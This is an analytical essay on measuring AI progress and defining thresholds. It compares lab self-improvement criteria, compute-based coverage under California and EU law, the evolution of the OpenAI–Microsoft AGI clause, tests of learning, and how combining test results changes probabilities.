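Output is easier to measure than progress, but it can be a misleading substitute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and each engineer was adding more lines per day than before. Doubling the lines of code may not double progress, especially if much of the extra code is for experiments that previously seemed not worth running.

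In May, OpenAI (2026) still called its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach. The framework has a different threshold for "Critical" self-improvement, which a model would cross by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by sustaining, for several months, a pace at which a new generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has no criterion for "superhuman" and that no outside evaluator assessed GPT-5.5 for self-improvement.

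The condition about speed is clearer, but OpenAI could confirm it only late. In OpenAI's example, a generation takes four weeks, so after three months at that pace, the company would have gone through about three generations before it could be sure the condition held.

Some of the companies' thresholds are also higher than others. Progress at three times the normal rate would cross Anthropic's threshold if automation was a plausible cause, but it would fall short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speedup. FutureSearch (2026) notes that Google has two levels for automated machine learning research and that its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. Readers therefore can't use statements about whether a threshold has been reached to compare how close the three companies are to automating their research.

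### Which models a law covers

Regulators need a criterion that companies can check before releasing a model and that courts can enforce. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to foundation models trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations," including the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

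The act also requires a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output." People could argue over this phrase as they do over definitions of AGI, but it rarely affects whether a model qualifies because the computing threshold excludes most models.

Computation is an input to AI, so it measures neither ability nor effects. It is a practical measure because developers can calculate it in advance and regulators don't have to agree on what intelligence is. But its relationship to ability changes as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match this year's 10^26-operation model with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The law would not cover either of the later models. A small model trained only on biology might also be dangerous while falling far below the threshold.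 As budgets grow, the law will also cover more models, including some that are far behind the leaders.

The EU's AI Act is more flexible. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but its developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate models below that level as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including benchmark results and numbers of users. Regulators can therefore correct mistakes in both directions, but this leads to more disputes about evidence. They could limit the disputes by using the amount of training computation to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need.

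### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A contract needs an even clearer criterion, because the parties may want opposite verdicts. For years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the published terms from 2019 onwards. The original contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

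| Date | Criterion | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" | Tasks, with no list or grading rule |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | Systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion | Economic effect |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Expert judgment |
| April 2026 | Payments run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" | A date and a payment cap |

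The 2019 wording is almost the same as that of OpenAI's charter and just as open to dispute. The reported profit condition concerned the ability to generate profit, which accountants can't audit. Actual profits seem easier to verify, but waiting for them could have delayed the decision until long after the technology existed. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

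Under terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October, its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue until an independent panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. Fletcher and Khan observe that such a threshold can reward delay and ambiguity even when the technology hasn't changed. Using an independent panel reduces this problem, but if the definition of AGI is vague, the verdict may depend on who the panelists are.

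In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced the current terms, which don't mention AGI. Willison concluded from their phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. By the time Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" that September, OpenAI's revenue payments no longer depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

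A fixed date does not depend on technological change, which is an advantage if both parties mainly want certainty. A party that needs protection from a particular effect can name that effect in the contract instead. For example, a company that hires an outside call center could reserve the right to renegotiate the price once AI handles more than half of the calls.

### When to test learning

All of these uses except a fixed date depend on how AI will perform in the future, which a sample of today's tasks may not fully measure. Suppose two models each handle 80% of the insurer's current claims correctly. The company then introduces flood insurance, which has unfamiliar rules. One model reaches 80% on flood claims after 20 worked examples and the other after 2,000, a difference that no sample of the old claims could have shown.

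The insurer could have written rules for a fictional type of policy and measured how quickly each model learned them. Because the rules would be new, the test would also show whether high scores on ordinary claims came partly from training on similar material. It would probably be a better guide than ARC-AGI, because learning an insurance manual is more like the work than learning a game is.

Tests of learning are most useful for work that nobody can sample yet, such as the research that AI developers might automate in a few years. They are less useful for a one-year hiring decision in a stable business. An insurer, for example, would do better to spend the money on a larger sample of real claims.

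### Combining several measures

Using several measures protects a forecaster against the flaws of each one, as long as the flaws differ. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can automate research, and has two tests. Each test detects a model with this ability 80% of the time and gives a false alarm for 10% of models without it. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on whether the tests make the same mistakes:

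- One positive result raises the probability from 20% to 67%.
- Two positive results raise it to 94% if the tests make mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 67%. Two sets of coding problems graded by software might come close to this.
- One positive and one negative result from independent tests give a probability of 31%.

In the last case the developer has done twice as much testing and is still unsure, so it should decide before testing how it will act if the results conflict. If one alarm is enough to trigger safeguards, the developer will miss only 4% of the models that can automate research, but it will take unnecessary precautions with 19% of the others. If it waits for both alarms, it will take unnecessary precautions with only 1% of the others, but it will miss 36% of the models that can automate research. Anthropic and OpenAI both join the conditions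 in their thresholds with "or," which is sensible if a missed model would do more harm than an unnecessary delay. A company that would lose contractual rights once a threshold was met would have good reason to prefer "and," because that makes the threshold harder to meet.

Real disagreements between measures are harder to interpret because nobody knows the measures' error rates. When OpenAI's pretraining loss and the capability indexes diverged in 2026, loss may have been misleading, the indexes may have missed some of the progress, or gains from other kinds of training may have slowed. These explanations lead to different forecasts. A forecaster who hasn't said in advance which measure they will use for which question can choose the one that supports their original prediction.

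The insurer might face a simpler version of this problem a year from now, if its chosen model passes 80% of the sampled tasks but staff hours per claim have hardly fallen. Before it buys a better model, it should find out how often employees use the current one and how long they spend checking its output.
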